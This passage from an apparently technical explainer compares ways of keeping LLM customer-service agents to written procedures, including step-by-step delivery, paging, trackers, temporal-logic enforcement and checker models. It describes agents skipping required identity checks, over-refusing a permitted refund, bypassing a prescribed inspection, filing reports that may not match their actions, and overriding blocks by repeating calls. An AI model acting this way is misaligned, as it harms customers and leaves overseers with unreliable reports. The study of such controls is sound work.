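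Suppose the shop gives its five refund rules to two models. A customer writes that the $80 kettle she bought ten days ago arrived cracked and that she needs the money by Friday. All of this is true, and the SOP permits the refund once the agent has confirmed her identity and checked the order date.

Model A has a strong tendency to help. It accepts the customer's "ten days ago" instead of checking the date, and pays without verifying her identity or opening the order, both of which are required.

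Model B is cautious. It verifies her identity and finds that the order is ten days old. But she has asked for the money by Friday, and the SOP forbids promising a date, so Model B treats the whole request as forbidden and refuses it. It should have issued the refund and told her that the timing depends on her bank.

The shop might try to fix Model A by adding "If you are in any doubt, do not issue a refund." Suppose that both models are equally good at telling permitted requests from forbidden ones, with a d′ of 2, and differ only in caution. Suppose too that the new sentence makes both more cautious by the same amount, 1 unit on the scale used to calculate d′. The results would be:

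| Model | Permitted refunds issued | Forbidden refunds blocked | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, original SOP | 98% | 50% | 74% |
| Model A, with the new sentence | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| Model B, original SOP | 69% | 93% | 81% |
| Model B, with the new sentence | 31% | 99% | 65% |

The same sentence improves Model A's results and makes Model B's much worse, although neither model has become better or worse at judging refunds. If the shop instead added a reminder to approve eligible refunds, and this lowered caution by half as much, Model B would rise to 84% on both measures and Model A's average would fall to 65%. More precise rules could help both models. "Verify identity and open the order before every refund" addresses Model A's mistake, and "A request for a payment date is not a reason to refuse" addresses Model B's.

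### Whether newer models differ less

Newer models in the same family can usually handle more rules. In Vasileva's test, GPT-5.2 began failing more than half the time at two rules, GPT-5.4 Pro at three and GPT-5.5 at seven. Claude Opus 4.6 reached that point at three rules and Claude Opus 4.7 at six. This progress widened the gap with models that had improved less. Kimi K2.6 failed more than half the time with a single rule, though its missing answer tags may have contributed.

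Newer models don't always have better judgement. In tests by Li, Zhang and colleagues, GPT-5.4 was much less selective than DeepSeek R1, an older model.

Wording may matter less to stronger models. On the same 100 mathematics problems, the choice of prompt changed GPT-4o's score by up to 9 points and GPT-5's by only 2. But GPT-5 solved 97% of the problems without instructions, so the prompts had little room to improve its score.

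Good wording can also narrow the gap between models. Among the 12 models that McCauley and colleagues report in detail, the best and worst were 65 points apart with the plain rule and 29 points apart with the warning about overrides. The gap widened to 59 points when the models also had to use the scripted refusal.

In customer service, Xiao and colleagues tested only two Gemini models with and without an SOP. Both were of the same generation, so the comparison can't show whether the gap has narrowed since 2025.

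## Giving the model one step at a time

A model with the whole SOP in its prompt has to track its place in the procedure as well as carry out the current step. A program can instead track the model's place and show it only the current step. In the refund shop, the model would first see an instruction to ask for the customer's email address and call `verify_identity`. When the check succeeded, the program would replace that instruction with the next one, to open the order and read its date. The program would add the $200 limit to the prompt only after the model had found that the order was recent enough.

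Such systems differ mainly in whether ordinary code, a server that relies on the model's reports, or the model itself keeps track of the current step. The choice matters a good deal, since GPT-4o-mini improved sharply under one arrangement and got much worse under another.

### Code picks the next step

Balaji and colleagues tested the first arrangement on JourneyBench, their collection of 703 simulated conversations about loans, online shopping and telecoms. Each node in an SOP's graph contains one task, the tools for it and the conditions for leaving it. In a loan application, for example, a tool in the risk-assessment node returns a risk level. If the level is "acceptable", the code moves the conversation to node 7, and if it is "high", to node 8. The code then replaces the old node's instructions and tools with the new node's. The model doesn't choose the next node, and it can only call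 tools from the current one.

The comparison agent had the whole SOP in one prompt, with the same conditions written as if-then statements. It could use every tool from the start and had to track its own position in the procedure.

A conversation scores 0 if the agent's tool calls differ from the expected sequence, whether a call is missing, extra or out of order. If the sequence matches, the score is the share of arguments the agent got right across all the calls. This is a strict test of whether the agent followed the expected sequence, but a poor measure of harm. Suppose a refund needs four arguments: an email address for the identity check, an order number for the lookup, and an order number and an amount for the payment. An agent that makes the right calls but pays $900 instead of $80 scores 0.75, while one that pays the right amount but looks up the order twice scores 0.

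Each cell below gives the score with the whole SOP in the prompt, then with one node at a time. The last column averages the three domains.

| Model | Ordinary cases | A tool fails | Customer lacks information | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.871 → 0.873 | 0.511 → 0.857 | 0.309 → 0.530 | 0.564 → 0.717 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.720 → 0.718 | 0.326 → 0.816 | 0.263 → 0.414 | 0.437 → 0.649 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.234 → 0.504 | 0.285 → 0.776 | 0.240 → 0.453 | 0.253 → 0.578 |
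| Llama 3.3 | 0.237 → 0.311 | 0.264 → 0.345 | 0.256 → 0.332 | 0.252 → 0.330 |

When code controlled the order of the steps, GPT-4o-mini did better than GPT-4o did with the whole SOP. But both GPT models improved only in conversations where a tool failed or the customer didn't have a required detail.

The experiment can't separate the benefit of a shorter prompt from the benefit of taking tools away. In one pair of examples, a telecoms customer's identity check failed because of a server error, and the customer then asked about outages in the area. GPT-4o, which was given the whole SOP, looked up the outage anyway. GPT-4o-mini, which was given only one node, replied that it had no tool for that. It stopped because the code had withheld the tool, and it may not have understood the procedure any better than GPT-4o did.

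Controlling the order of steps also doesn't ensure that the agent passes the right arguments to its tools. In a loan conversation, the one-node agent fetched the applicant's credit report and then asked the applicant for the score in it. The applicant said 720, but the agent reported 700, the example value in the tool's description.

All four models date from 2024. Balaji and colleagues work at Observe.AI, whose one-node agents handle more than 6,000 calls a day in clients' contact centres. The researchers so had a commercial interest in the result, and they also wrote the prompt for the agent that performed worse.

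### A server releases each step

Schabert and Peters used a looser arrangement in a larger and more recent trial. A server holds the SOP, and the model calls a tool named `run_sop` to get the current step, carries it out, reports the result and receives the next step. In *sop-mcp*, an open-source server that also has a `run_sop` tool, the agent reports the step's number along with the result. The server fixes the order of the steps but moves on when the model reports a step complete, so the model could still report a step it hadn't done.

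The trial covered 15,475 runs in July and August 2026, with four open-weight models and 13 domains from Amazon's SOP-Bench. Both versions of the agent received the same precisely worded SOP and differed only in how it was delivered. The table covers the 12 domains where Schabert and Peters could measure whether a run followed the procedure. A run counted as following it if the model called at least half of the expected tools.

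| Model | Runs that followed the procedure | Correct answers from those runs, as a share of all runs | Change in all correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 76% → 95% | 61.0% → 67.5% | +2.3 points |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 86% → 97% | 78.6% → 79.0% | −2.5 points |
| GLM 5 | 92% → 99% | 84.8% → 82.0% | −4.7 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 95% → 99% | 85.5% → 83.8% | −3.8 points |

The small model, Ministral, gained 6.5 points of accuracy when only correct answers reached by following the procedure were counted. Its total number of correct answers rose only slightly, and that increase could be due to chance. About two-thirds of the 6.5-point gain came from answers that it had previously reached by a shortcut and now reached by following the procedure. The three larger models got fewer answers right overall.

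Whether that is a loss depends on whether the company needs the procedure followed or only the right answer. With one step at a time, correct answers from runs that skipped the procedure fell from 2.1–4.5% of runs to 0.2–0.3%. In a procedure for vetting businesses, such shortcuts had produced 31–49% of each model's correct answers. Given the whole SOP, DeepSeek got 73 of 90 cases right there, but it skipped most of the prescribed checks in 36 of those. Given one step at a time, it got only 35 right, none of them by a shortcut. Its accuracy fell by about half, but a compliance officer who could accept only properly checked answers would see a drop from 37 to 35.

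The adherence results for the larger models depend on how strictly adherence is defined. When Schabert and Peters required every expected tool instead of half of them, adherence fell under step-by-step delivery, from 87% to 84% for GLM and from 89% to 83% for Kimi. They argue that the stricter test is unreliable because SOP-Bench doesn't list the tools each task needs. Researchers have to infer the list from successful runs, which favors whichever delivery method supplied those runs. The drop in shortcuts held under every definition they tried for Ministral, but depended on the definition for the other models.

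Giving the stronger models one step at a time made them more predictable. DeepSeek used its most common sequence of tools in 78% of the runs that followed the procedure, up from 65%. When classifying dangerous goods, GLM used one sequence instead of six. Ministral followed the procedure more often but used about 50% more sequences, with most of the increase in procedures with many branches.

Results were mixed in the customer-service domain, the most relevant one here. Ministral's procedure-backed accuracy rose from 58% to 70%, while DeepSeek's fell from 85% to 69%, Kimi's from 82% to 76% and GLM's from 92% to 88%. The list of expected tools for this domain came from successful runs with the whole SOP, which may have biased the comparison against step-by-step delivery.

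The method also made each run 2.1–2.9 times as expensive and at least twice as long, because the program resent the growing conversation to the model at every step. Caching would reduce the cost. Ministral with single steps cost $0.010 per run, about half as much as Kimi with the whole SOP, but it was 18 points less accurate on the procedure-backed measure. In this trial, unlike in JourneyBench, giving a small model one step at a time did not make it outperform a large one.

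### The model turns the pages

Yu and colleagues gave the model more of the work. They used SOPBench, which checks the agent's actions as well as the final database, and wrote a program that compiles its machine-readable conditions into pseudo-code. Each customer request becomes a main function, and each rule becomes a smaller function that the main one calls. Part of the refund SOP, without the $200 limit, might look like this:

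```
issue_refund:
  1. call identity_confirmed → result 1
  2. if result 1 does not hold: refuse, citing the evidence
  3. call order_is_recent → result 2
  4. if result 2 does not hold: refuse, citing the evidence
  5. issue the refund

identity_confirmed:
  1. rule: the email address must match the account
  2. check it with verify_identity(email)
  3. return whether the rule holds, with the tool result as evidence
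```

The researchers gave each model the SOP in three forms: the benchmark's official text, the whole pseudo-code program, and the same program one function at a time. In the last form, which they call paging, the model first sees only `issue_refund`. It sends a "call" command to a tracker, and the software shows it `identity_confirmed` instead. The model checks the email address and sends "return" with its verdict, and the software brings back `issue_refund` at line 2.

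The software stores the position, but only the model's commands change it. If the model fails to return, it keeps looking at the wrong function. Nothing stops the model from calling one of the bank's tools at the wrong moment, although the log records the call.

The table gives the share of 125 banking tasks that each model passed.

| Model | Official text | Whole pseudo-code | Paged pseudo-code |
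|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 70.4% | 86.4% | 92.8% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 85.6% | 85.6% | 88.8% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 81.6% | 81.6% | 84.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 79.2% | 86.4% | 85.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.6% | 68.8% | 54.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.8% | 75.2% | 48.8% |

Yu and colleagues left out nine permitted requests after an initial screening. If those count as failures, DeepSeek's scores are 65.7%, 80.6% and 86.6%, in the same order.

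The pseudo-code clearly helped DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini and did not significantly harm any model. The code syntax wasn't essential, since DeepSeek scored 88.0% when the researchers rewrote the compiled program as ordinary prose with the same checks in the same order. It scored 76.8% when they only added instructions for verifying each rule to the official text. An SOP author can therefore probably get much of the benefit without a compiler by stating each rule together with how to check it and what happens if the check fails, in the order the agent needs them.

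Paging, by contrast, helped DeepSeek and hurt GPT-4o-mini. DeepSeek's gains were almost all in refusals. It correctly handled 68.6% of forbidden requests with the official text, 93.0% with the whole program and 100% with paging. Its success on permitted requests stayed between 72% and 77%, so it wasn't simply refusing more. When GPT-4o-mini went from the whole program to paging, its success fell from 69% to 23% on permitted requests and from 78% to 60% on forbidden ones. In 19 of its 64 failures with paging, it reached the right result without breaking a rule and failed only the check on the sequence of calls. Counting those as successes would bring its score to 64.0%, still below the 75.2% it got with the whole program.

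The gains in the bank domain are a few points on 125 tasks, which alone leaves some doubt about them. But across all seven SOPBench domains, paging raised DeepSeek's score from 88.2% to 92.9% and Qwen3.7-Plus's from 85.7% to 91.1%. Paging hurt Qwen2.5-7B. On the six domains other than hotels, it made the model fail 237 tasks it had passed without paging, and pass only 59 it had failed.

Paging gives the model about 570 characters of procedure at a time instead of about 10,000, but it doesn't save money because moving between functions takes extra calls to the model, typically 14 per task instead of 6. With paging, DeepSeek processed almost twice as much text in total.

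### Keeping one's place without being asked

The models that performed worse with paging could still identify their position in the program. Yu and colleagues stopped four models, including GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-7B, and asked them to reconstruct their position and what they had established so far. All four scored between 0.91 and 0.99 out of 1.

The researchers then looked for signs that a model was using this knowledge without being asked about it. In conversations where the agent had completed the customer's request, they counted its later calls to the bank's tools, since an agent using this knowledge should stop once it has finished. With paging, GPT-4o-mini made 0.37 more of these surplus calls per conversation than with the whole program, and Qwen2.5-7B made 0.57 more. The other four models made fewer with paging. GPT-4o-mini often kept verifying conditions for an action it had already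 taken.

Yu and colleagues conclude that the weaker models lack discipline rather than ability, and they advise companies to check a model's discipline before using paging. But their measure is too noisy to decide which models pass. When they repeated the experiment, GPT-4o-mini's figure was once as low as +0.12, while one of the strong models reached +0.15. The check also requires running the agent with and without paging, so a company that does it can compare the success rates directly.

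### Why GPT-4o-mini gained in one test and lost in the other

GPT-4o-mini's average score rose from 0.437 to 0.649 in JourneyBench but fell from 75.2% to 48.8% in the paging experiment, although both showed it only the current part of the procedure. The most likely explanation is that code moved the model through the procedure in JourneyBench, while with paging the model had to move itself. This is an inference, because the two experiments used different tasks, scoring rules and simulated customers, and neither team tested the model both ways. JourneyBench also removed the tools for other steps, which paging did not.

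A control experiment by Yu and colleagues complicates the explanation. When GPT-4o-mini issued the same tracking commands with the whole program in view, it lost only about 7 points, which could be chance. It lost another 19 when it could see only the current function. Operating the tracker may therefore hurt mainly when the rest of the program is hidden, because one wrong command then removes the instructions the model needs. But Qwen2.5-7B did just as badly when it saw the current function first and the rest of the program below it, so hiding the rest can't be the only problem.

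Better evidence comes from tests that change the tracker but keep the model and tasks the same. *PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 on the airline, retail and telecom tasks of *τ²-Bench*. In one version, the agent's own prompt included a graph of the procedure. In another, a second copy of GPT-5.4 read the conversation before each reply, worked out which step of the graph each request had reached and told the agent what to do next. Code stored the position between turns. The table shows the share of tasks on which all four attempts succeeded.

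| Domain | No graph | Graph in the agent's prompt | Outside tracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 46.0% | 48.0% | 62.0% |
| Retail | 57.5% | 35.0% | 72.5% |
| Telecom | 25.0% | 32.5% | 67.5% |

Even for a 2026 model, then, having the graph helped much less than having an outside tracker follow it. The gain was largest in telecom, where the procedures are long chains of diagnosis, instruction and verification. The tracker had an added advantage because it could remove an account change that the graph didn't yet allow, once per customer message. It also added about $0.40 to the cost of each conversation. The retail and telecom figures come from only 40 tasks each.

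Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, compared showing a model its position in a task with telling it what to do. Their agent managed a purchasing project for a user who asked for steps out of order, cancelled one and mentioned finished steps again. With only the transcript, Qwen3-235B, answering without a reasoning phase, handled 38% of the conversations without a mistake. An accurate checklist of finished, blocked and cancelled steps raised this to 55%. A direct instruction at each turn, such as a statement that the step was already done, raised it to 84%. In one conversation, the agent noted that the checklist marked a step as done but carried it out again anyway.

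A capable model can also benefit from keeping its own record. Qwen3-235B succeeded 70% of the time when Zhang and colleagues told it to write and update its own list of finished steps, a higher rate than with the accurate checklist. This fits the paging results, in which the stronger models gained from operating the tracker. When it had a reasoning phase, Qwen3-235B succeeded 80% of the time with only the transcript, and adding the checklist did not improve the result.

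Outside tracking has its own weakness, which is that the tracker can misidentify the step the customer is talking about. In the purchasing project, an LLM identified the step almost perfectly when requests used standard phrases. When the researchers reworded the requests, it was still right 97.6% of the time, but the agent's success rate with direct instructions fell from 92% to 58%. The conversations had 44 turns, so at 97.6% accuracy per turn, about two-thirds of them would contain at least one misreading. One misreading can be enough to make a conversation fail, because an agent that follows its instructions will skip a necessary step if the tracker marks that step as done.

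### What the model can no longer see

JourneyBench's code chooses the next step using only tool results. This avoids misreading the customer, but the code also can't follow a customer who wants to depart from the planned steps. *FlowAgent* (Shi, Cai and colleagues, 2025) describes customers who change their request midway, skip or revisit steps, or give unrelated answers to questions. A patient booking a hospital appointment might pause to ask about a medical condition, and the graph would need extra paths for that question at every step.

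In JourneyBench, an applicant who first said "salaried" and then "self-employed" could easily correct himself because the tools for recording and validating income belonged to the same node. But the graphs contain no loops. In such a graph, a refund customer who realised at the payment step that she had given the wrong order number would have no way back to the lookup. Developers can reduce the problem by putting steps that customers often revisit into one node.

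The model also loses the ability to look ahead. Schabert and Peters found the largest losses in procedures that work like decision trees. Averaged over the four models, procedure-backed accuracy fell by 21.6 points in video classification and by 14.0 in one version of a procedure for detecting referral abuse. The video figure may be biased in the same way as the customer-service one, but the referral figure isn't. A model that sees only one step may settle a question too early, because the later branches show which details will matter. In the refund shop, an agent at the identity step couldn't tell a customer who asks for $900 that a human colleague will have to approve it.

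The program also has to repeat general rules, such as the ban on promising a payment date, at every step. If that ban appears only with the payment instruction, the agent can break it while still asking for an email address.

A company may not have to hide the rest of the SOP from the model. Yu and colleagues tested a version in which DeepSeek saw the current function first and the complete program below it. Across the seven domains, DeepSeek passed 88.2% of tasks with the plain program, 91.0% with the current function on top and 92.9% with only the current function. More than half of the gain came from making the current step prominent. For a strong model, it may be reasonable to accept a pass rate about two points lower so that the agent can answer questions about what happens next.

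### Faulty procedures

An agent that sees one step at a time can't make up for mistakes in the SOP. In pilot runs on the customer-service domain, Schabert and Peters found that the model was 14 points less accurate when it received the SOP step by step than when it received the whole SOP at once. The model wrote a short report after every step, and these records showed that the failures came from steps 9 and 10, which decide whether a case is resolved or needs escalation. The SOP listed the escalation test first, so the model escalated cases without considering whether they were resolved. An LLM agent given the failed records corrected the order of the tests within a minute, and the gap shrank to 4 points.

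With the whole SOP in the prompt, the same fault would have shown up only as wrong answers, and someone would have had to read the conversations to find the cause. But the researchers used the step records to debug the SOPs, so they corrected faults that appear when the model gets one step at a time. Searching ordinary conversations in a similar way might have led to different corrections that favoured giving the model the whole SOP.

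The records also revealed a broken tool in a warehouse-inspection procedure. The SOP required the agent to validate a barcode and choose the next step based on the result. DeepSeek V3.2, following the SOP one step at a time, did this in every run, but the benchmark marked 55% of its answers wrong. The tool reported a match or mismatch based on whether the purchase-order number was even. Its results differed from the answer key in 62 of 150 cases, so an agent that relied on it could score at most 58.7%.

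With the whole SOP, DeepSeek scored 57% instead of 45%, because it ignored the tool and read the barcode result from a column in the input data. Anyone judging by accuracy alone would have missed the fault and chosen the agent that bypassed the inspection. Schabert and Peters left the procedure out of their main results.

Such records are only as reliable as the model that writes them. A report that the agent verified a customer's identity doesn't prove that it called `verify_identity`, so a company should compare the reports with the log of tool calls. Yu and colleagues' pseudo-code makes this easier by requiring each verdict to cite the tool result behind it, so a program can find any verdict without a citation. But their tracker still lets the action go ahead, and they recommend separate checks in the tools for anything the company can't undo.

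## Checking the agent's actions in code

A limit inside the refund function can reject a $900 payment because the call includes the amount. The call's contents aren't enough to enforce the identity rule, because an $80 refund complies with the SOP only after an identity check. To enforce that rule, a program between the model and the tools has to record earlier calls and their results, and inspect every proposed call before the tool runs. The rule is then a hard constraint, provided that no call can reach a tool by another route.

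### The refund rule as an automaton

ContrAgent, the system behind the coded rules in the SOPBench comparison by Xiao and colleagues, expresses such rules in temporal logic, which adds operators for the order of events to ordinary logic. In slightly simplified notation, two of the refund rules look like this:

```
(not issue_refund)  W  identity_confirmed
G (issue_refund → amount ≤ 200)
```

W means the left side must hold until the right side becomes true, or forever if it never does. G means "always". The first formula forbids any refund before the customer's identity is confirmed, and the second forbids any single refund above $200. The condition `identity_confirmed` becomes true only when `verify_identity` returns a match. If the first formula required only a call to that tool, the agent could refund an impostor who had failed the check.

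Software can compile the two formulas into an automaton, a machine with a few states and a table that gives the next state for each event:

| Current state | Identity confirmed | Refund up to $200 | Refund over $200 | Any other event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified | Verified | Violation | Violation | Unverified |
| Verified | Verified | Verified | Violation | Verified |

Every conversation starts in "Unverified". Suppose the agent calls `verify_identity` and gets a match, opens the order and proposes an $80 refund. The automaton moves to "Verified" at the first step and stays there, so the refund goes through. In another conversation, `verify_identity` finds no match and the agent proposes the $80 refund anyway. The automaton is still in "Unverified", where any refund leads to "Violation", so the program blocks the call. ContrAgent then removes the rejected call from its record, so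 the automaton stays in "Unverified" and the agent can still verify the customer and try again.

The automaton enforces only these two formulas. It would let the agent open the order before the identity check, which the SOP also forbids, so a third formula is needed with `get_order` in place of `issue_refund`. It would also let a customer collect $900 as five refunds of $180. ContrAgent keeps counters for quantities that build up during a conversation, so a formula could cap the number of refunds, but someone must first decide what the SOP's $200 limit was meant to cover.

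Other rules depend on facts in the company's database. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated customer who had paid by credit card and wanted the refund sent to a PayPal account. The retailer allows refunds only to the original payment method or an existing gift card. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had this rule in its prompt but attempted the PayPal refund. The paper's system, Agent-C, looks up the original payment method before it allows the refund call. With Agent-C in place, the agent refused and passed the customer to a human.

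Agent-C checks each call while the model is still generating it. With an open-weight model, it can discard part of a call and let the model continue from there. Commercial providers don't expose the probabilities this requires, so with their models Agent-C discards the whole call and asks again. On *τ-bench*, compliance with the coded rules rose from 77% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 84% to 100% for GPT-5. The 100% follows from the design, because Agent-C enforces the rules that the score measures. The share of tasks completed in compliance is more informative, and it also rose, by 3.4 points for Claude and 4.5 for GPT-5.

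### What the agent does after a block

When ContrAgent blocks a tool call, by default it returns a message that identifies the rule, explains the problem and, where possible, gives the next step, such as "call `verify_identity` first". A rule can instead redirect the call to a safe alternative or hand the case to a human. In the refund shop, the agent should retry the call if it was blocked for a missing identity check, but a human colleague should handle a $900 refund.

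*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) measured how much it matters to explain to the agent why its call was blocked. The study ran five Qwen models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, on the three domains of *τ²-Bench*. In one set-up nothing checked the calls, in another the agent learned only that its call had not run, and in the third it also received the violated rule and a hint.

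| | No checks | Block only | Block with a reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| Blocked calls | none | 983 | 719 |
| Blocked actions that the agent later carried out properly | none | 5.5% | 9.1% |

At least 33 forbidden calls changed the database without checks, and none did with them. Giving the agent a reason for each block clearly reduced pointless repetition. It also raised task completion by 2 points over blocking without a reason, but that difference could be chance. Even with a reason, most blocked actions never went through, which is often the right outcome because many were things the agent should not have done at all.

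Sankar and colleagues also tried redirecting, in which software searches for a small change that would make a blocked call legal. It found one for 88 of the 252 calls that failed because of a wrong value, usually in about 2 milliseconds. In 64 of these, the change was to send the refund to the original payment method. The search ran on recorded conversations, so no agent received these corrections. The search also needs a definition of which changes preserve what the customer wants. For example, cutting a $900 refund to $200 would make the call legal, but the customer would be $700 short and no colleague would have seen the case.

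Larger models also tend to do better with the checks. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* used *τ²-Bench* to test adding coded rules to agents that already had the written rules in their prompts. The table shows the share of tasks on which all four attempts succeeded, without and with the code.

| Model | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 64% → 72% | 77.2% → 78.9% |
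| GPT-5.2 | 34% → 62% | 64.0% → 67.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% → 68% | 74.6% → 77.2% |

Gemini's drop of four tasks out of 50 may be noise, but GPT-5.2's gain of 14 is less likely to be. The gains came from tasks in which the code had blocked an action. The median check took less than a millisecond, so speed is not a reason to leave the checks out.

### "Never before" and "must eventually"

The program can enforce "no refund before an identity check" immediately, because nothing later in the conversation can undo the violation once an unverified refund appears. The rule that the agent must send a larger refund to a human is written in temporal logic as G (large_refund_due → F transfer_to_human), where G means "always" and F means "eventually". An agent that hasn't transferred the customer by the tenth turn may still do so at the eleventh, so the program can't determine whether the agent broke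 this rule until the conversation ends.

ContrAgent therefore treats an unmet duty as pending. When the agent tries to finish, the program reminds it of every duty still open and records a violation if the agent finishes anyway. The reminder helps if the agent closes the conversation, but not if the customer has already hung up.

An SOP author can avoid the problem by tightening the rule. With the operator X, which means "at the next action", the formula becomes G (large_refund_due → X transfer_to_human), and the program can reject anything except the transfer as soon as the duty arises. This is stricter than the original SOP, since the agent can no longer answer a last question before the handover. A limit of three actions, for example, would allow time for such a question and still define when the program should step in.

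### Scoring violations, and the cost of ending the conversation

The same formulas can grade a finished conversation. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, give each rule a weight and calculate:

compliance = 1 − (total weight of violated rules ÷ total weight of all rules)

Their weights are 4 for the overall order of the calls, 3 for the order of a particular pair, 3 for the number of calls to a tool, 2 for taking the right branch, 1.5 for values given in the prompt and 1 for an exact match of all values. Suppose the refund SOP has one rule of each kind, so the weights total 14.5. If an agent opens the order and pays $80 before verifying the customer, it breaks the rule on the overall order of the calls and the rule that puts verification before payment, so it scores 1 − 7/14.5, or 0.52.

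A second agent does everything in order but pays $180 for an $80 kettle. It violates only the exact-match rule and scores 0.93. Elkoussy and Perez gave values low weights so that one early arithmetic slip would not greatly lower the score. That makes sense for measuring procedure, but a shop would want its own weights.

They then tested seven models with no blocking, with blocking and a warning, and with blocking that ended the run after three violations of the same rule. The tasks had no customers. The models followed written procedures with loops and branches, using artificial tools with names like `tool_a` that did fixed arithmetic. The first three columns show compliance, and the last column shows correct answers without blocking and with blocking and a warning.

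| Model | No blocking | Block and warn | End the run | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 | 33% → 30% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 | 51% → 91% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 | 43% → 40% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 | 56% → 79% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 | 99% → 84% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 | 94% → 71% |
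| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 | 83% → 77% |

Blocking with a warning improved compliance for five models and slightly reduced it for the two that had complied best without it. Ending the run was the worst setting for three models on these figures, although Elkoussy and Perez write that it was the worst for four. Once its run is ended, a model can't recover from an early mistake or make the remaining calls that the procedure requires. In a real shop, stopping halfway could also leave a return registered with no refund issued, so handing over to a human seems a better last resort.

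The accuracy results are less encouraging than those for compliance. Five of the seven models gave fewer correct answers under block-and-warn, and the small average gain in accuracy comes entirely from Gemma-4-31B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

Block-and-warn also let the model override a block by immediately repeating the identical call, which the program treated as deliberate. Models did this after only about 1% of warnings about order and 4% of warnings about values, but a shop should not give its agent this option for refunds.

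### Constraints on words

The ban on promising a payment date applies to the agent's messages, and a program can act on these at three points. The earliest is during generation. A language model picks each piece of text from a list of candidates with probabilities, so software that controls this step can remove a banned term from the list or force a required phrase. This method needs the same access to the model as Agent-C's finer method, which rules out most commercial models. It is also crude, because a ban on "Friday" would stop the agent from confirming that the customer placed her order on a Friday but still let it write "before the weekend".

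An output filter checks the finished reply before the customer sees it. ContrAgent's formulas can refer to text patterns in the model's output and to the length of a reply, so an author could forbid any message that matches "refund" followed by a weekday. Such filters produce many false alarms when violations are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 replies contain a promise, and the filter catches 9 of them but also flags 5% of the harmless replies. It would then stop about 59 messages, 50 of them harmless. That may be acceptable if the agent only has to rephrase them, but much less so if each one goes to a human.

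The third option is to let the model choose from approved sentences, as the Thai debt-collection agent does. A shop could do this only for risky subjects, for example by approving one sentence about payment timing and letting the model write freely about everything else. Required sentences are even simpler to handle. When the agent calls `transfer_to_human`, the program can send the fixed announcement itself, so the model doesn't have to reproduce it.

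### Rules that depend on the conversation

*PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) sorts the 43 rules in the airline procedure of *τ²-Bench* by the information a checker needs. Fourteen need only the values in the proposed tool call. Ten more need the result of an earlier lookup, such as the customer's membership level, and code can run that lookup or find the result in its records. The remaining 19 involve the conversation, such as whether the customer gave a reason for cancelling, whether the agent offered insurance, or whether anyone asked for compensation. Code can easily check a few of these, such as the ban on sending a message together with a tool call, but most require understanding what people said.

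Checks that rely on keyword lists can block valid actions. One coded airline rule in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* blocks a booking with luggage unless the customer has asked for bags. According to Kang and colleagues, such conditions search the messages for terms on a hand-made list. If a customer wrote "I'm bringing my skis and a trunk", the search might find no match, and the rule would then block her valid booking.

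Kang and colleagues compared ToolGuard, whose code can't read the conversation, with a second model that reads all of it before each account change. The table shows how often all four attempts at a task succeeded, across 50 airline tasks.

| Agent | No checks | Code without the conversation | Second model with the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46% | 52% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 58% | 78% |
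| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 44% | 60% |

On tasks that required an account change, the code cut Claude's success from 50% to 19%. It blocked too many legitimate changes, and its fixed error messages led agents to retry blindly.

These results look much better for using a second model as a checker than those of the SOPBench experiment, in which adding one left Gemini 2.5 Flash completing only 24% of permitted requests. Part of the reason may be that Kang and colleagues' checker could read the conversation. When they hid the conversation from a simpler version of the checker, none of the 104 runs that required an account change succeeded. A model's verdict is still a soft check, and this checker examined only account changes, so an agent could promise a refund without making a tool call and never trigger it.

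Sankar and colleagues' design asks the customer to confirm on a separate screen, so that code can check for consent without interpreting the conversation. Each confirmation covers one exact action and works once, so a "yes" to an $80 refund can't authorise a second refund. In their experiments, another model simulated the screen and sometimes recorded confirmations wrongly, an error that a real button would avoid.

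*Think Before You Act* (2026) divides the rulebook into small questions, 86 for the airline. An independent reviewer answers them before each change to the database, and each tool has its own rule for when to allow the change. Narrow questions such as "Did the customer agree to this price?" are probably easier to answer reliably than "Does this comply with the SOP?"

Some violations would remain hard to catch. If a customer asks, "So I'll have it by Friday?" and the agent answers, "You're all set!", the reply implies a promise but contains no suspicious words. If an agent wrongly tells a customer with a ten-day-old order that refunds are no longer possible, a program that checks tool calls would miss the error because the agent made no call.

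### When the coded rule is wrong

Code applies a mistaken rule as strictly as a correct one. Two of the example rules that Kamath and colleagues use to explain Agent-C show how easily a rule can be wrong. One requires the agent to look up the customer by email before opening an order, but the retailer also accepts a name and zip code. Taken literally, the rule would lock out a legitimate customer who identified herself that way. The other allows a refund to any payment method whose identifier contains "gift_card", while the SOP says an *existing* gift card. Somebody else's card would pass unless the refund tool makes its own check.

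A model can also make mistakes when it translates the rules. Kang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 turn the airline's rules into checklists and then compared the two by hand. Of the 43 rules, the checklists captured 34 exactly, eight partly and one not at all. They also gave one group of passengers three free bags instead of four. The checking model could detect this discrepancy because it was given the original rules too, whereas compiled code has no second source to check against.

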